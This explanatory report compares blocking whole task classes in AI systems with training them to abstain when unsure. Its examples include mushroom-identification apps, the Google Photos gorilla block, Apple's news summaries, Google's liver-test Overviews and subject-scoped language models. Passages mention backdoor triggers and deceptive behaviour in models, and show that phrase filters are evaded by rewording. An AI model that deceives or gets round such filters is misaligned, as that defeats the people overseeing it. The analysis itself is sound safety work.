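# Removing failure-prone capabilities versus training AI systems to recognize their own competence

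## Two ways to keep an AI system from acting where it fails

Capability exclusion and learned abstention are two ways to keep an AI system from acting on tasks it performs unreliably. Under capability exclusion, the developer prevents the system from performing a whole class of tasks, regardless of how likely it is to succeed on a given case. Under learned abstention, the system can attempt any task in the class, but it learns from data to predict when its answer would probably be wrong and declines those cases. For example, a nature app uses exclusion if it never names mushrooms, and abstention if it names most mushrooms but returns no name for a photograph it would probably misidentify.

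Two incidents reported in 2026 show why the choice matters. A man in the Chinese province of Zhejiang picked wild mushrooms and ate them after an AI tool answered that they were not poisonous. He was taken to intensive care with acute kidney failure and muscle breakdown. In Hong Kong, a woman threw away a whole dish of cooked seafood after an AI tool identified an unfamiliar small crab in it as a highly poisonous species. Both cases come from 新华网's *大“申”说辟谣* (2026), a fact-checking column on the website of the state news agency Xinhua.

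Blocking every question about the safety of wild food might have spared the man, but it would have left the woman without her warning. A system that declined only doubtful cases could have served both of them, but only if its confidence had been low on the mushrooms and high on the crab. Its confidence might not have followed that pattern. In 千龙网's *用AI鉴别毒蘑菇，结果人进了ICU……AI为啥会掉链子？* (2026), a longer account on a Beijing news site, the AI professor Qian Yaguan explains that image recognizers match statistical patterns in pixels and have no concept of a mushroom or a toxin. Dim light, an odd angle or a smear of mud can cause them to make mistakes. According to the article, when the training data have gaps, such a system still gives an answer and doesn't mark it as a guess.

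Errors of this kind are common. According to the news report *Mushroom foragers warned against using AI apps for identification*, researchers writing in the journal *npj Science of Food* tested 12 identification tools on more than 100 photographs of nearly 60 species. The best tool failed almost one time in seven and the worst more than nine times in ten. The tools compute a ranked list of probabilities but show the user a single name with no indication of doubt, so their makers discard information that could help the tools abstain. The French food safety agency's *Mushroom picking* (ANSES, 2025) advises foragers not to rely on recognition apps at all. Yang (2026), in *Why AI might be behind a surge in cases of mushroom poisoning*, reports that in November 2026 French poisoning specialists were warning of a jump in cases that they suspected AI identification had caused.

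This report covers unreliable capabilities, such as mushroom identification. Dangerous capabilities are a different problem because they do harm when they work, as when a chatbot gives correct instructions for making a nerve agent. Developers block such requests too, often with the same tools, but better accuracy strengthens the case for excluding weapons instructions while weakening the case for excluding mushroom identification. Abstention doesn't solve the problem of dangerous requests, because a system that declines when it is likely to be wrong will still answer the ones it can answer well. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of abstention in language models (the text-generating programs behind chatbots), treats a model's lack of knowledge and a conflict with human values as separate grounds for declining. It notes that the question of human values is hard to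 express in terms of a model's confidence.

### Where a developer can enforce an exclusion

Developers can build an exclusion into the interface, into a filter that recognizes excluded requests, or into the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's output.

An interface can exclude a capability by omitting a tool or a label. Gather, an app for people who forage for wild food, has no photo identification. In the app's help page *Does this app identify plants and mushrooms for me?*, Jesse explains that eating a species solely because an app named it is not much better than eating a random plant, and that several dozen other apps already offer identification. The page recommends one of them, iNaturalist, for general use. The exclusion completely prevents photo identification within Gather, but a user who wants a name for a mushroom can get one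 from another app within a minute.

A missing label is a weaker barrier than a missing tool. A classifier, a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of categories, can rank only those categories, and it will do so for any photograph. Flora Incognita, a free plant-identification app, added fungi and lichens in 2025 and now distinguishes about 3,000 species of them. Before then, it had no correct label for a mushroom, but that alone did not stop it from offering a wrong one. One tool in the *npj Science of Food* test identified a mushroom as an apple. To make a classifier refuse such inputs, the developer needs to add a check that detects when an input belongs to none of the categories.

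One such check is a filter, which examines each request before the model handles it, or each answer before the user sees it, and blocks anything in the excluded class. Wen and colleagues describe several designs, built mostly to catch harmful or manipulative requests. One removes suspicious words from a request and measures how much better a language model predicts the remaining text. Another group trained a detector of offensive language by having people attack it, repairing it, and having people attack it again. The same techniques can also detect requests that a system handles badly.

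Blocking excluded tasks with a filter can still depend on learned judgement. A photograph with the question "would this go in a risotto?" contains no word for mushroom or poison, so the filter has to recognize the case from the picture, which usually takes a model trained on examples. The filter can miss an excluded task, which the system then performs anyway (leakage), or block a case that the system would have handled correctly (over-refusal). Suppose that 10,000 of a million requests concern mushrooms, and that a filter catches 95% of those while wrongly stopping 1% of everything else. It lets 500 mushroom questions through and blocks 9,900 requests that had nothing to do with mushrooms. For a rare class of tasks, even a low false-alarm rate can cause far more over-refusals than leaks, though not necessarily more harm.

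Exclusion in the weights means training the model to refuse a topic, or never giving it the ability. Most of the work that Wen and colleagues review uses fine-tuning, a further round of training on chosen examples. They report that a small number of safety examples reduced harmful responses without loss of general ability, but too many made models overly defensive. Trained refusals can also weaken. In work they cite, further fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data made well-behaved models less safe. A refusal learned this way may leave the underlying ability in place, a possibility that is important for testing.

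Fine-tuning is also a standard way to teach abstention. The developer replaces a model's wrong answers with "I don't know" and trains on the result. The two approaches therefore differ in what triggers a refusal, not in where it is enforced. An excluding system declines a request because of its subject, while an abstaining system declines based on how likely it is to get that particular request wrong.

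### Coverage and selective risk

Selective prediction is the formal framework for systems that can either answer or decline. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) gives the usual definition, in which a selective predictor is a pair of functions, f and g. The first, f, produces an answer to the input x, and g determines whether the system releases that answer (g(x) = 1) or declines (g(x) = 0). In practice, g compares a confidence score with a threshold. A confidence estimator is any procedure that assigns such a score to an answer.

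Coverage is the fraction of cases the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. If a system faces N questions, answers C correctly and E wrongly, and declines the rest, its coverage is (C + E)/N and its selective risk is E/(C + E). Raising the threshold normally lowers both. A system that excludes mushrooms altogether has zero coverage on mushrooms, and its selective risk there is undefined because it gives no answers.

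The share of questions a model answers and its accuracy on those questions mean little separately. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, imagine one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. As a share of all questions, the first model does better on wrong answers, with 0.05% against 8%, but worse on right answers, with 4.95% against 72%. Overall accuracy counts a declined question as a wrong answer, while the rate of wrong answers counts it as a right one, so a model could improve on the second measure by withholding answers at random.

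The example also doesn't show which model is better at choosing what to decline. The model that answers more questions might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% it was most confident about. Testing this requires comparing the two at matched coverage, meaning the same fraction of questions answered. Zhang and colleagues go on to use matched coverage to test several ways of training language models.

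*Evaluating species identification apps as a tool for small plot-based surveys* (Wanigasinghe, Haughland and colleagues, 2026) tested the recognition model of the plant identification app Flora Incognita on 5,291 field photographs of 119 species from Alberta, Canada. In normal use, the app returns no name when its best score is below 0.2, and several candidate names when the score is between 0.2 and 0.7. Only 209 photographs, about 4%, scored below 0.2. Among the photographs kept for the accuracy analysis, the top suggestion was right 79.2% of the time. The threshold therefore gives a coverage of roughly 96% and a selective risk of roughly 21%. Botanists doing the same kind of survey are right in an estimated 90% to 95% of cases. The app's error rate may be acceptable for casual identification, but not for deciding whether to eat a plant.

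### When declining is the better choice

The right threshold depends on what a mistake costs. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the optimal rule for a recognition system that may reject an input instead of classifying it. The rule follows from a short calculation. Let a right answer earn 1 point, declining earn 0, and a wrong answer cost L points. If the system's best answer has a probability p of being right, then answering earns on average

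p × 1 − (1 − p) × L.

Declining earns 0, so answering is the better choice only when this quantity is above zero. Rearranging p > (1 − p)L gives p(1 + L) > L, and therefore

p > L/(1 + L).

When a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, L is 1 and the threshold is 0.5. When the harm is nine times the good, L is 9 and the threshold rises to 0.9. When the harm is 999 times the good, the system should not answer if its confidence is below 0.999.

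Later papers usually write the rule in different units. The penalty is 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong one and c for a rejection, and the system answers only when p exceeds 1 − c. The two versions agree if c = 1/(1 + L), so L = 9 corresponds to a rejection penalty of 0.1. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, points out that c should stay below 0.5, the average penalty for guessing at random. With two possible answers, the likelier one always has a probability of at least one half, so a system facing L = 1 would never have reason to decline. An app choosing among thousands of species could have reason to decline at L = 1, because its best guess may well have a probability of 0.3.

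Applied to the two imaginary models of Zhang and colleagues, the scoring gives the following totals over 10,000 questions.

| | Answers 5% | Answers 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 495 | 7,200 |
| Wrong answers | 5 | 800 |
| Declined | 9,500 | 2,000 |
| Total score when L = 1 | 490 | 6,400 |
| Total score when L = 9 | 450 | 0 |

The bolder model is far ahead when the penalty for mistakes is small. The other model overtakes it at an L of about 8.4, and at L = 9 the bolder model does no better than a model that never answers. Testing cannot settle which of the two is preferable until someone decides how bad a wrong answer is.

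The rule can also be used to work out what a given threshold assumes. If Flora Incognita's scores were true probabilities, a cut-off of 0.2 would be right for a user to whom a wrong name does a quarter as much harm as a right name does good. The harm can also differ between answers to the same question. Wrongly calling something poisonous wastes a dinner, but wrongly calling it safe can destroy a kidney, so one tool could reasonably call things poisonous at modest confidence and almost never call anything safe. Forbidding only the verdict "safe to eat" would also be an exclusion, but a much narrower one than a ban on the subject, and it would have kept the warning about the crab.

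Chow's rule assumes that the probability p is known. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that in real problems such probabilities usually are not known, and cites work in which the rule performed poorly when the estimates were badly off. The 2021 survey calls the rule inappropriate for confidence scores that come from data, because they are inexact. That seems too strong as practical advice, since no other kind of score is available and a system does not need p exactly. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) observes, the system needs only to place p on the correct side of the threshold, so errors in the estimate do harm when they move a case across it. With a rejection cost of 0.2, for example, the system should answer if the true probability is 0.88 and also if it is 0.96.

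### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can be good in calibration but useless in discrimination, or the reverse. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the example that answers with 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. Discrimination is how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is measured by how often the success had the higher confidence, across all pairs of one success and one failure.

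Consider a model that is right on 70 questions out of 100 and reports 70% confidence on every one. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores give it no basis for choosing which questions to decline. If L is 4, the threshold is 0.8, so the model declines everything and scores 0. Lowering the threshold below 0.7 makes the model answer everything and score 70 − 30 × 4 = −50.

A second model is also right on 70 questions, but it reports 90% confidence on 50 questions, of which it gets 45 right, and 50% on the other 50, of which it gets 25 right. It is also calibrated, and it discriminates between easier and harder questions. At the same threshold, it answers only the first 50 and scores 45 − 5 × 4 = 25. A third model sorts the questions into the same two groups but reports 99% for the easier group and 95% for the harder one. It discriminates just as well as the second model, but its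 confidence is too high, so it answers every question and scores −50.

The third model is easy to repair. A developer with a record of its past answers can see that a reported 99% means 90% and a reported 95% means 50%, then correct the figures or move the threshold. This doesn't work for the model that always reports 70%, because relabelling one number only yields another single number. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025), a doctoral thesis on selective prediction, shows more generally that simple recalibration after training cannot fix a faulty ranking of right and wrong answers. For a developer who wants a system to abstain, discrimination is therefore harder to obtain than calibration.

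Published results often don't separate calibration from discrimination. The Brier score, a popular measure, is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. The model that always reports 70% scores 0.21, and the model that reports 90% and 50% scores 0.17. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the difference comes entirely from discrimination. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) warns that a lower Brier score does not by itself demonstrate better calibration.

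Wanigasinghe and colleagues found that two existing nature apps, Flora Incognita and iNaturalist, gave their wrong suggestions with lower confidence than their right ones. Both apps had the lowest confidence in correct names for grasses and similar plants, where they also made the most mistakes.

### When conditions change

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases developers used to build or test a system and the cases it encounters in use. For mushroom apps, the shift can come from ordinary conditions. According to the report on the *npj Science of Food* study, accuracy collapses in poor light, when undergrowth is in front of the specimen, and when mushrooms have already been cleaned for the kitchen or are still at the young button stage.

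None of this affects how well an exclusion in the interface blocks the excluded task, since a missing tool stays missing in poor light. A filter is more vulnerable, because people may phrase or photograph their requests in ways that its training examples did not include, which increases leakage. The boundary itself can also become outdated, because a developer draws it around the failures known at the time. If new conditions make the system fail at a permitted task, the exclusion offers no protection, and if a better model masters the excluded task, the exclusion becomes over-refusal until somebody lifts it. Developers of driverless taxis address this problem by stating an operational design domain, the conditions of place, weather and road type under which the vehicle is designed to work.

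Learned abstention can in principle adapt without anyone manually changing which inputs the system handles. Confidence may fall on a dark photograph and recover on a clear one, and coverage may grow as the model improves. But the confidence estimator, like the model, learned from past cases. If new cases differ from those, accuracy can drop while the confidence scores stay the same, and the system then keeps answering with a selective risk that nobody has measured.

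The Alberta study contained a small shift of this kind. Flora Incognita's model had not been trained on seven of the plant species that Wanigasinghe and colleagues photographed, and the researchers submitted those pictures to see which names and confidence scores it would return. Any species name would be wrong because the correct one was not among the model's labels, so the only good response at the species level was to decline. The model did pick the right genus, the group of closely related species to which the plant belongs, in 61.5% of the photographs. That is useful to a botanist but may be no help to a forager, since the mushroom genus *Amanita* contains both the edible Caesar's mushroom and the death cap.

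## Features withdrawn after errors: Google Photos, Apple and Google Search

Google and Apple have withdrawn AI features after public errors. Google Photos stopped responding to certain words, Apple's phones stopped summarizing notifications from certain categories of app, and Google Search stopped showing AI summaries for certain search phrases. A company can make all of these changes in the interface or a filter, without changing the model that made the errors.

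### The gorilla label in Google Photos

Google released Photos as a separate app in May 2015. The app labelled the people, places and things in users' pictures to make them searchable. A couple of months later, the software developer Jacky Alciné found that it had labelled photos of him and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas", a word with a long history as a racist insult. In The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023), two former Google employees blame the training data, which contained too few photos of Black people. They add that Google hadn't had enough employees test the feature before launch.

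Google apologized and stopped using the label. According to PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas*, an executive also promised "longer-term fixes", including better recognition of dark-skinned faces.

In 2018 Wired tested that promise by running 40,000 images containing animals through the app. Photos was good at finding pandas and poodles but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey", according to New York Magazine's *Google Removed Gorillas From Search to Fix Racist Algorithm* (2018). A Google spokesperson confirmed the block. Đuđić Kalinin's *There, I fixed it* adds that Google had blocked "gorilla" in 2015 and the other three words more recently.

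In Wired's test, Photos could find capuchin and colobus monkeys as long as the search did not include the word "monkey". The software therefore still recognized these animals, and the block depended at least partly on what the user typed.

The New York Times ran a smaller test in 2023, with 44 images of people, animals and everyday objects. Google Photos found cats, kangaroos and most other animals. It found no gorillas and missed two kinds of ape and monkey that it had found for Wired five years earlier.

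| Search term | Wired's test, 2018 | The New York Times, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Gorilla, chimpanzee, monkey | Nothing | Nothing |
| Baboon, orangutan | Found | Nothing |
| Gibbon, marmoset | Found | Not reported |
| Lemur | Not reported | Found |

Google had probably widened the block again. The two tests used different pictures, and a set of 44 can't have contained many baboons, so a recognition failure could explain one missing animal. It is less likely to explain why searches stopped finding any apes or monkeys but still found lemurs, which are more distant relatives of humans. Marconi, a Google spokesman, also told the newspaper that the exclusion covered anything the app might label a monkey or ape.

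Apple Photos gave nearly the same results, returning a picture for "gorilla" only when the word itself appeared in it, as on a roll of Gorilla Tape. Apple declined to comment. Of the other two products tested, Microsoft's OneDrive found no animals of any kind, and Amazon Photos returned a mixture of primates for a gorilla search.

The 2023 test also covered Google Lens, which searches the web with a photograph instead of words. Lens suggested a breed for a dog but gave no name for a gorilla, a chimpanzee, a baboon or an orangutan. It did show "visual matches", which for the gorilla were photos of other gorillas. Google had evidently stopped Lens from naming gorillas without removing its ability to recognize them.

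Users lost little. A person with 8,000 pictures has to scroll to find the ones from the ape house. The New York Times cited only one complaint, posted on Apple's support forum in 2019, from someone whose phone "can't find monkeys". The loss is greater for a primatologist or a zookeeper, but they can sort their pictures by hand.

The block may still be in place. Museum of Failure's undated online exhibit, *Google PHOTOS*, describes it as still active nearly a decade after the incident. Shah (2026), in *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature*, reports complaints that the app's newer search, built on Google's Gemini model, struggles to find a picture of a monkey at the zoo. This is weak evidence that the block remains, because the search also struggles with other simple requests. The 2023 test appears to be the most recent systematic one.

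### Leaving the block in place or repairing the error

Google has given two reasons for the block. In 2018 its spokesperson told Wired that image labelling was still at an early stage and "nowhere near perfect". In 2023 Marconi said that the benefit of the label "does not outweigh the risk of harm." Better technology would remove the first reason but might never remove the second, because few people search for gorillas and the insult is severe however rarely it occurs. In neither statement did Google say how accurate labelling would have to be for the label to return.

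Margaret Mitchell, a co-founder of Google's Ethical AI group who worked with the Photos team after the incident, told The New York Times that she supported the removal "at least for a while". She argued that with billions of users, even a one-in-a-billion error will happen to someone, and a single case can do great social damage. Shah puts Google Photos at more than 1.5 billion monthly users and trillions of files. If one trillion of those files showed people, an error rate of one in a billion would still leave 1,000 pictures of people labelled as gorillas. Google would need to test about three billion photographs of people without a single error to show with 95% confidence that the rate was no higher than that.

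This is a serious problem for learned abstention. In principle, Google could restore the label and display it only when the software's confidence is very high. Under Chow's rule, if a wrong label does a million times as much harm as a right one does good, the app should show the label only when confidence exceeds 0.999999. But a confidence estimator is trained on past mistakes, and there would be almost none in that range.

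In a similar case, Google kept the label but raised its threshold. Kayser-Bril's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* describes a 2020 experiment by the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch with Google Vision, an online labelling service. The service labelled an infrared thermometer a "gun" when a dark-skinned hand held it, and a "tool" when the group put a light overlay on the same hand. Google apologized, and the service then used the label "gun" only at a high level of certainty. Customers could still detect guns, which many of them presumably need more than gorilla detection. The change reduces the number of wrong labels but doesn't address why skin colour affected the score.

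Critics of the gorilla block make the same complaint. Vicente Ordóñez, who studies computer vision at Rice University, asked The New York Times how anyone could trust the software "for other scenarios" if the problem remained unsolved. On this view, a system that confuses dark-skinned people with animals has learned too little about dark-skinned people, so it can also make errors with labels that nobody has thought to remove.

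Removing "gorilla" from a list of labels doesn't prevent the same insult through a broader label such as "animal". Years after the Google Photos incident, Google's Nest security camera mistook some Black people for animals in internal testing, according to a person who worked at the company at the time. Google fixed the problem before customers had the product, but the block in Photos had not prevented it. Kayser-Bril also found that Google Vision gave the label "Mammals" to a picture of cartoon characters with dark skin but not to a lighter version of it. With other cartoon characters, adding a dark overlay was usually enough to change the label from human to animal. An iPhone filed some pictures of Black people under "Animal", although it labelled images erratically and had done the same to a white colleague's children.

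OpenAI's image model CLIP made the same kind of error as Google's. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, reports a test in which the model sorted photos of faces into categories that included "animal", "chimpanzee", "gorilla" and "orangutan". CLIP put 4.9% of all the images into one of those four categories, with a rate of about 14% for images of Black people and under 8% for every other racial group. The paper notes that such results depend on which categories the tester offers, which is one reason deleting a label can hide an error without correcting the model.

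Newer models can still make this kind of mistake. In *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026), Google's Gemma-3 correctly described an upright portrait of an elderly man, but called him "a very old proboscis monkey" when the picture was on its side and a gorilla when it was upside down. One portrait is not enough to estimate an error rate, and Google Photos may run on a different model. But the example shows that accuracy on ordinary upright pictures would not be enough to justify lifting the block.

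Google worked on the underlying problem, and Marconi said the company had improved its technology by consulting experts and diversifying its image collections. That work led to another problem in 2019, when contractors collecting face scans of darker-skinned people for a different feature reportedly targeted homeless people and students. Ordóñez speculated that Google and Apple could by now distinguish primates from people but were keeping the block because of the risk to their reputations. He may be right, but people outside the companies can't easily check, because the app shows neither errors nor improvement with the label while it is blocked.

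Mitchell and Ordóñez disagree less than they seem to. Google's block, imposed within days of the incident, was easy to defend, and the company presented it as a stopgap. Deciding what should happen next is harder, because the stopgap removes most of the public pressure to finish the repair.

### Apple's news summaries

Apple's withdrawal lasted months instead of years. In late 2024 the company's set of AI features, Apple Intelligence, began condensing several notifications from an app into one short alert on the iPhone's lock screen. Silicon UK's *Apple Suspends AI-Generated News Notifications After Errors* lists several false summaries. One, under the BBC's logo, stated that Luigi Mangione, the suspect in the killing of an insurance executive, had shot himself. Another named Luke Littler as world darts champion before the event had taken place, and a summary of New York Times alerts reported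 that the Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu had been arrested.

Apple at first resisted calls to withdraw its notification summaries. The BBC complained about the feature in December 2024, Reporters Without Borders asked Apple to disable it, and Britain's National Union of Journalists called for its removal. Apple offered only to make clear which notifications the software had summarized. About a week later, in January 2025, it announced that summaries for news and entertainment apps would be "temporarily unavailable" while it worked on improvements. The BBC welcomed the decision.

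The withdrawal had an unusually clear boundary, which iDownloadBlog's *iOS 26 beta 4 revives AI-summarized news notifications on your iPhone* identifies as the App Store's News and Entertainment categories. Every app in the store has a category, so the phone can look it up without analyzing the notification's content. A headline's wording can't affect this check, and the rule covers a new news app as soon as the app has its category.

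But an app's category is only a rough guide to which summaries will go wrong. The exclusion didn't cover a newspaper's newsletter in a mail app or a headline quoted in a friend's text message, though both are about as hard to summarize as a news alert. It did cover a streaming service's alerts about new episodes, where a mistake would hardly matter. PhoneArena's *Apple quietly revives controversial news summaries in iOS 26 beta 4* says that the feature had worked well for app updates and social messages, which supports Apple's choice of boundary, though a garbled message from a relative is much less likely to become public than a false headline with the BBC's logo on it.

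Users lost little when Apple turned the summaries off, because the original notifications still arrived. These took up more of the screen, but each appeared as its publisher had written it. With such a good substitute, even a modest error rate was enough to justify the decision.

Apple brought news notification summaries back in 2025 with iOS 26, the next major version of the iPhone's operating system. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps* describes the setup screen in a test version, where users could turn on summaries for news and entertainment apps. A red warning read, "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines. Verify information." Users could also report bad summaries. According to AppleInsider, the screen had no warning for the other two groups, communication and social apps and all remaining apps. iDownloadBlog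 reported that news summaries turned on automatically, while most other reports describe a choice. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new* confirms that the finished version kept the feature.

It is unclear whether Apple fixed the error. The company said it had improved the summaries, according to Tom's Guide's *Apple Intelligence will summarize news again in iOS 26*. PhoneArena found no confirmation that Apple had retrained the system or added safeguards. Andrew Cunningham of Ars Technica considered the red disclaimer the main change, in a passage quoted by Pixel Envy's *Apple Intelligence News Summaries Are Back in the Fourth Beta Builds*.

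If he is right, Apple replaced an exclusion with a warning, not with abstention. The warning applies to every news summary, so, like the model that always reports 70% confidence, it doesn't help readers tell false summaries from true ones. A reader who follows the advice to verify has to open every story, which defeats the purpose of a summary. A version that abstained would show the original headlines whenever the software was likely to distort them, and summarize the rest.

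### Liver tests in Google Search

Google made a much narrower withdrawal in January 2026, when it removed some health-related AI Overviews, the summaries Gemini writes above the ordinary search results. A Guardian investigation had found that some of their answers about liver tests could put patients at risk. According to Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026), the summaries gave "masses of numbers, little context" and didn't account for a patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. Someone with serious liver disease could wrongly conclude from those numbers that a test result was normal and put off seeing a doctor.

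Google removed the summaries for two searches, "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and the same question about "liver function tests". People who typed either one saw short excerpts from ordinary web pages instead. The removal covered specific phrases, not health searches as a whole (Android Authority, *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice*, 2026).

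The Guardian found almost immediately that slightly reworded versions of the blocked questions could still bring up an AI Overview, according to International Business Times UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* (2026). Blocking specific phrases predictably leaves such gaps, because patients don't know which phrases are blocked and have no reason to use them. Someone holding a lab report might type the name of one enzyme and the number printed beside it, which asks the same thing without using any blocked phrase.

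People can get around a block by accident as well as on purpose. In Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026), a user reports that Google Photos refuses to search a private collection for "weed", "cannabis", "marijuana" or "joints". A search for "hemp" brings up the pictures. This block probably comes from a rule about drugs rather than difficulty recognizing the plant, but it fails in the same way as the liver block. It could also cause the opposite error, because "weed" and "joints" have other meanings, and a gardener or a carpenter could presumably run into the block while looking for something unrelated. Adding more words to such a list reduces leakage but tends to increase over-refusal.

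Google said that most of its summaries are accurate. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that its clinicians had reviewed The Guardian's examples and found that in many instances the information "was not inaccurate" and was supported by good websites. The company said it works on broad improvements when a summary lacks context. If most summaries are accurate, a narrow removal makes sense because it keeps the useful answers. Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust welcomed the removal but said that the underlying problem remained. Sue Farrington of the Patient Information Forum called it a first step. Google left up summaries about cancer and mental health that experts had also criticized.

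Google also says that it shows AI Overviews only when it has high confidence in their quality. This implies that the system already abstains when an answer is doubtful and that the two liver searches were exceptions.

Later evidence makes this hard to accept for health questions. For *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), Agnoli, Barna and colleagues submitted 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026, eight months after the removals. They took the questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI test set with physician-written grading criteria for each question. An AI Overview appeared for 96.4% of them. For 2,065 of the questions, the physicians had named a false or harmful claim that a good answer must avoid, and 22.2% of the Overviews made at least one such claim. Another AI model, GPT-4.1, graded the Overviews, and in a check it agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with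 one another.

These figures don't give an overall error rate, since the 22.2% applies only to questions where physicians had foreseen a specific mistake. HealthBench questions are also longer than typical searches, although the main findings held for the shorter ones. Even so, the system answered 96.4% of these varied medical questions, so it declined very few, whatever its confidence. Google may have fixed the liver answers, which the study did not examine separately, but it clearly had not stopped answering medical questions in general.

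When the Overviews lost points for accuracy, 89% of the loss came from missing content and 11% from false statements. The Guardian had earlier made the same complaint about the liver summaries, whose numbers could be correct for some people and still mislead the reader. A filter for false statements would miss most of these failures.

The links in an Overview are also little help in judging whether to trust its answer. Agnoli and colleagues estimate that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements that carried a citation and could be checked. How well the sources supported an answer was unrelated to its accuracy and completeness, and Overviews without sources scored about the same as those with them. Sources were missing from 17.6% of the Overviews on high-risk questions, compared with 6.4% on low-risk ones.

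Agnoli and colleagues urge Google to turn the Overviews off, or to refer people to a doctor, when a question is too complex or risky. This would exclude far more than two phrases, and their own results show that the boundary would be hard to place. The Overviews scored 52.4% on accuracy and completeness together for high-risk questions and 26.7% for low-risk ones. Much of that gap came from emergencies, where 94.9% of the Overviews sent people to care with appropriate urgency. But the Overviews still scored better on high-risk questions after the researchers left out the criteria about referral.

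Excluding questions by risk would thus remove many of the better answers, including advice to go to hospital. It could still be the right policy, because the required confidence rises with the harm a mistake can do, and a plain instruction to seek care could replace the emergency answers. Complexity is a better guide to accuracy, with a score of 76.7% on the simplest questions and about half that or less on the others. However, the researchers measured complexity by counting the criteria physicians wrote for each question. Google has no such count for a new search question, so it would have to train a model to estimate how hard the question is.

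## Language models restricted to one subject

The blocks at Google and Apple each covered a failure that had already become public. A developer can instead decide what a system is for and remove everything else. In *Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs* (2023), the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper calls this scoping. He argues that a language model in a high-stakes setting should contain only the knowledge its application requires.

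Casper's main reason is that nobody can list all of a model's failures in advance. His examples are hidden triggers planted in the training data, deceptive behaviour, and unforeseen misuse. A blacklist can cover only the failures a developer knows about, while a whitelist also covers unknown failures outside the permitted subject. If a pharmacy's chatbot cannot write software at all, the pharmacy doesn't need to find out which programs it would get wrong.

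Restricting a general model to one subject leads to over-refusal, since the model can do many things well outside that subject. This may not matter much to a pharmacy's customers, who can get a poem or a recipe from another chatbot. Deciding where the subject ends is harder, because a pharmacy chatbot also needs arithmetic for doses and enough geography to direct someone to the nearest branch. Casper accepts that many systems will need broad abilities.

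### Fine-tuning a model to refuse other subjects

The easiest way to restrict a model to one subject is with a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes every user's message. The developer uses it to name the permitted subject and tell the model to refuse everything else. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2024) compares this method with several kinds of training.

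The IBM researchers sorted their test material into ten kinds of task. In each experiment they permitted some kinds, trained the model to answer others with "I cannot answer that", and kept the rest out of training. They used the kinds they kept out to test whether the model would also refuse requests it had not been trained to refuse. Training used 2,048 permitted and 2,048 forbidden prompts.

Two of the experiments used Mistral-7B, a small open model. One permitted six text tasks, such as summarizing articles and continuing dialogues, and used maths and programming as the examples to refuse. The other swapped the two groups. Neither experiment's examples included question answering or general requests, such as recipes. The table gives the share of requests each model refused, with the model permitted to do text tasks first.

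| Method | Permitted tasks | Forbidden, kinds seen in training | Forbidden, new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 10% / 16% | 70% / 33% | 42% / 28% |
| Fine-tuning | 1% / 0% | 95% / 99% | 28% / 52% |
| Preference training | 1% / 1% | 100% / 100% | 54% / 78% |
| Circuit breakers | 10% / 16% | 100% / 100% | 79% / 96% |
| Probe | 19% / 4% | 100% / 100% | 91% / 93% |

After fine-tuning, the models almost never refused permitted requests, and they refused nearly all the forbidden requests that resembled their training examples. They refused only about half or fewer of the new kinds of forbidden request, and the model fine-tuned for text tasks did worse on these than the same model given only an instruction. It had apparently learned to recognize maths and programming prompts rather than to refuse everything outside its job. These averages cover only two new kinds of request, so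 the exact figures matter less than the size of the drop.

In principle, a whitelist covers requests that nobody foresaw, but a model that learns the whitelist from examples of what to refuse may fail to apply it to such requests. Adding variety to the examples helps more than adding more of them. Fine-tuning became much more effective when the researchers included more kinds of forbidden task, while most methods already worked well with as few as 128 examples.

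The other methods in the table have different trade-offs. Preference training uses a good and a bad reply to the same prompt to train the model to favour the good one. A probe is a small classifier that uses the model's internal activity to allow or block a request. The probe did best overall on new kinds of request but refused almost a fifth of the permitted text tasks.

Circuit breakers alter the model so that its internal activity on forbidden prompts no longer resembles the original model's, and it often responds with gibberish. When the researchers asked one such model for a letter to its younger self, it produced text beginning "words words TV, words TV". They counted this as a refusal, but a customer would probably report it as a fault.

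Fine-tuning did not reduce quality on the permitted tasks, for which the training included correct answers. The text-task model's score rose from 0.25 to 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Filtering the training data

Casper compares fine-tuning to a thin wrapper around whatever a model learned in pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict ordinary text. Filtering changes pretraining itself. The developer removes a subject from the pretraining data so that the model has little chance to learn it.

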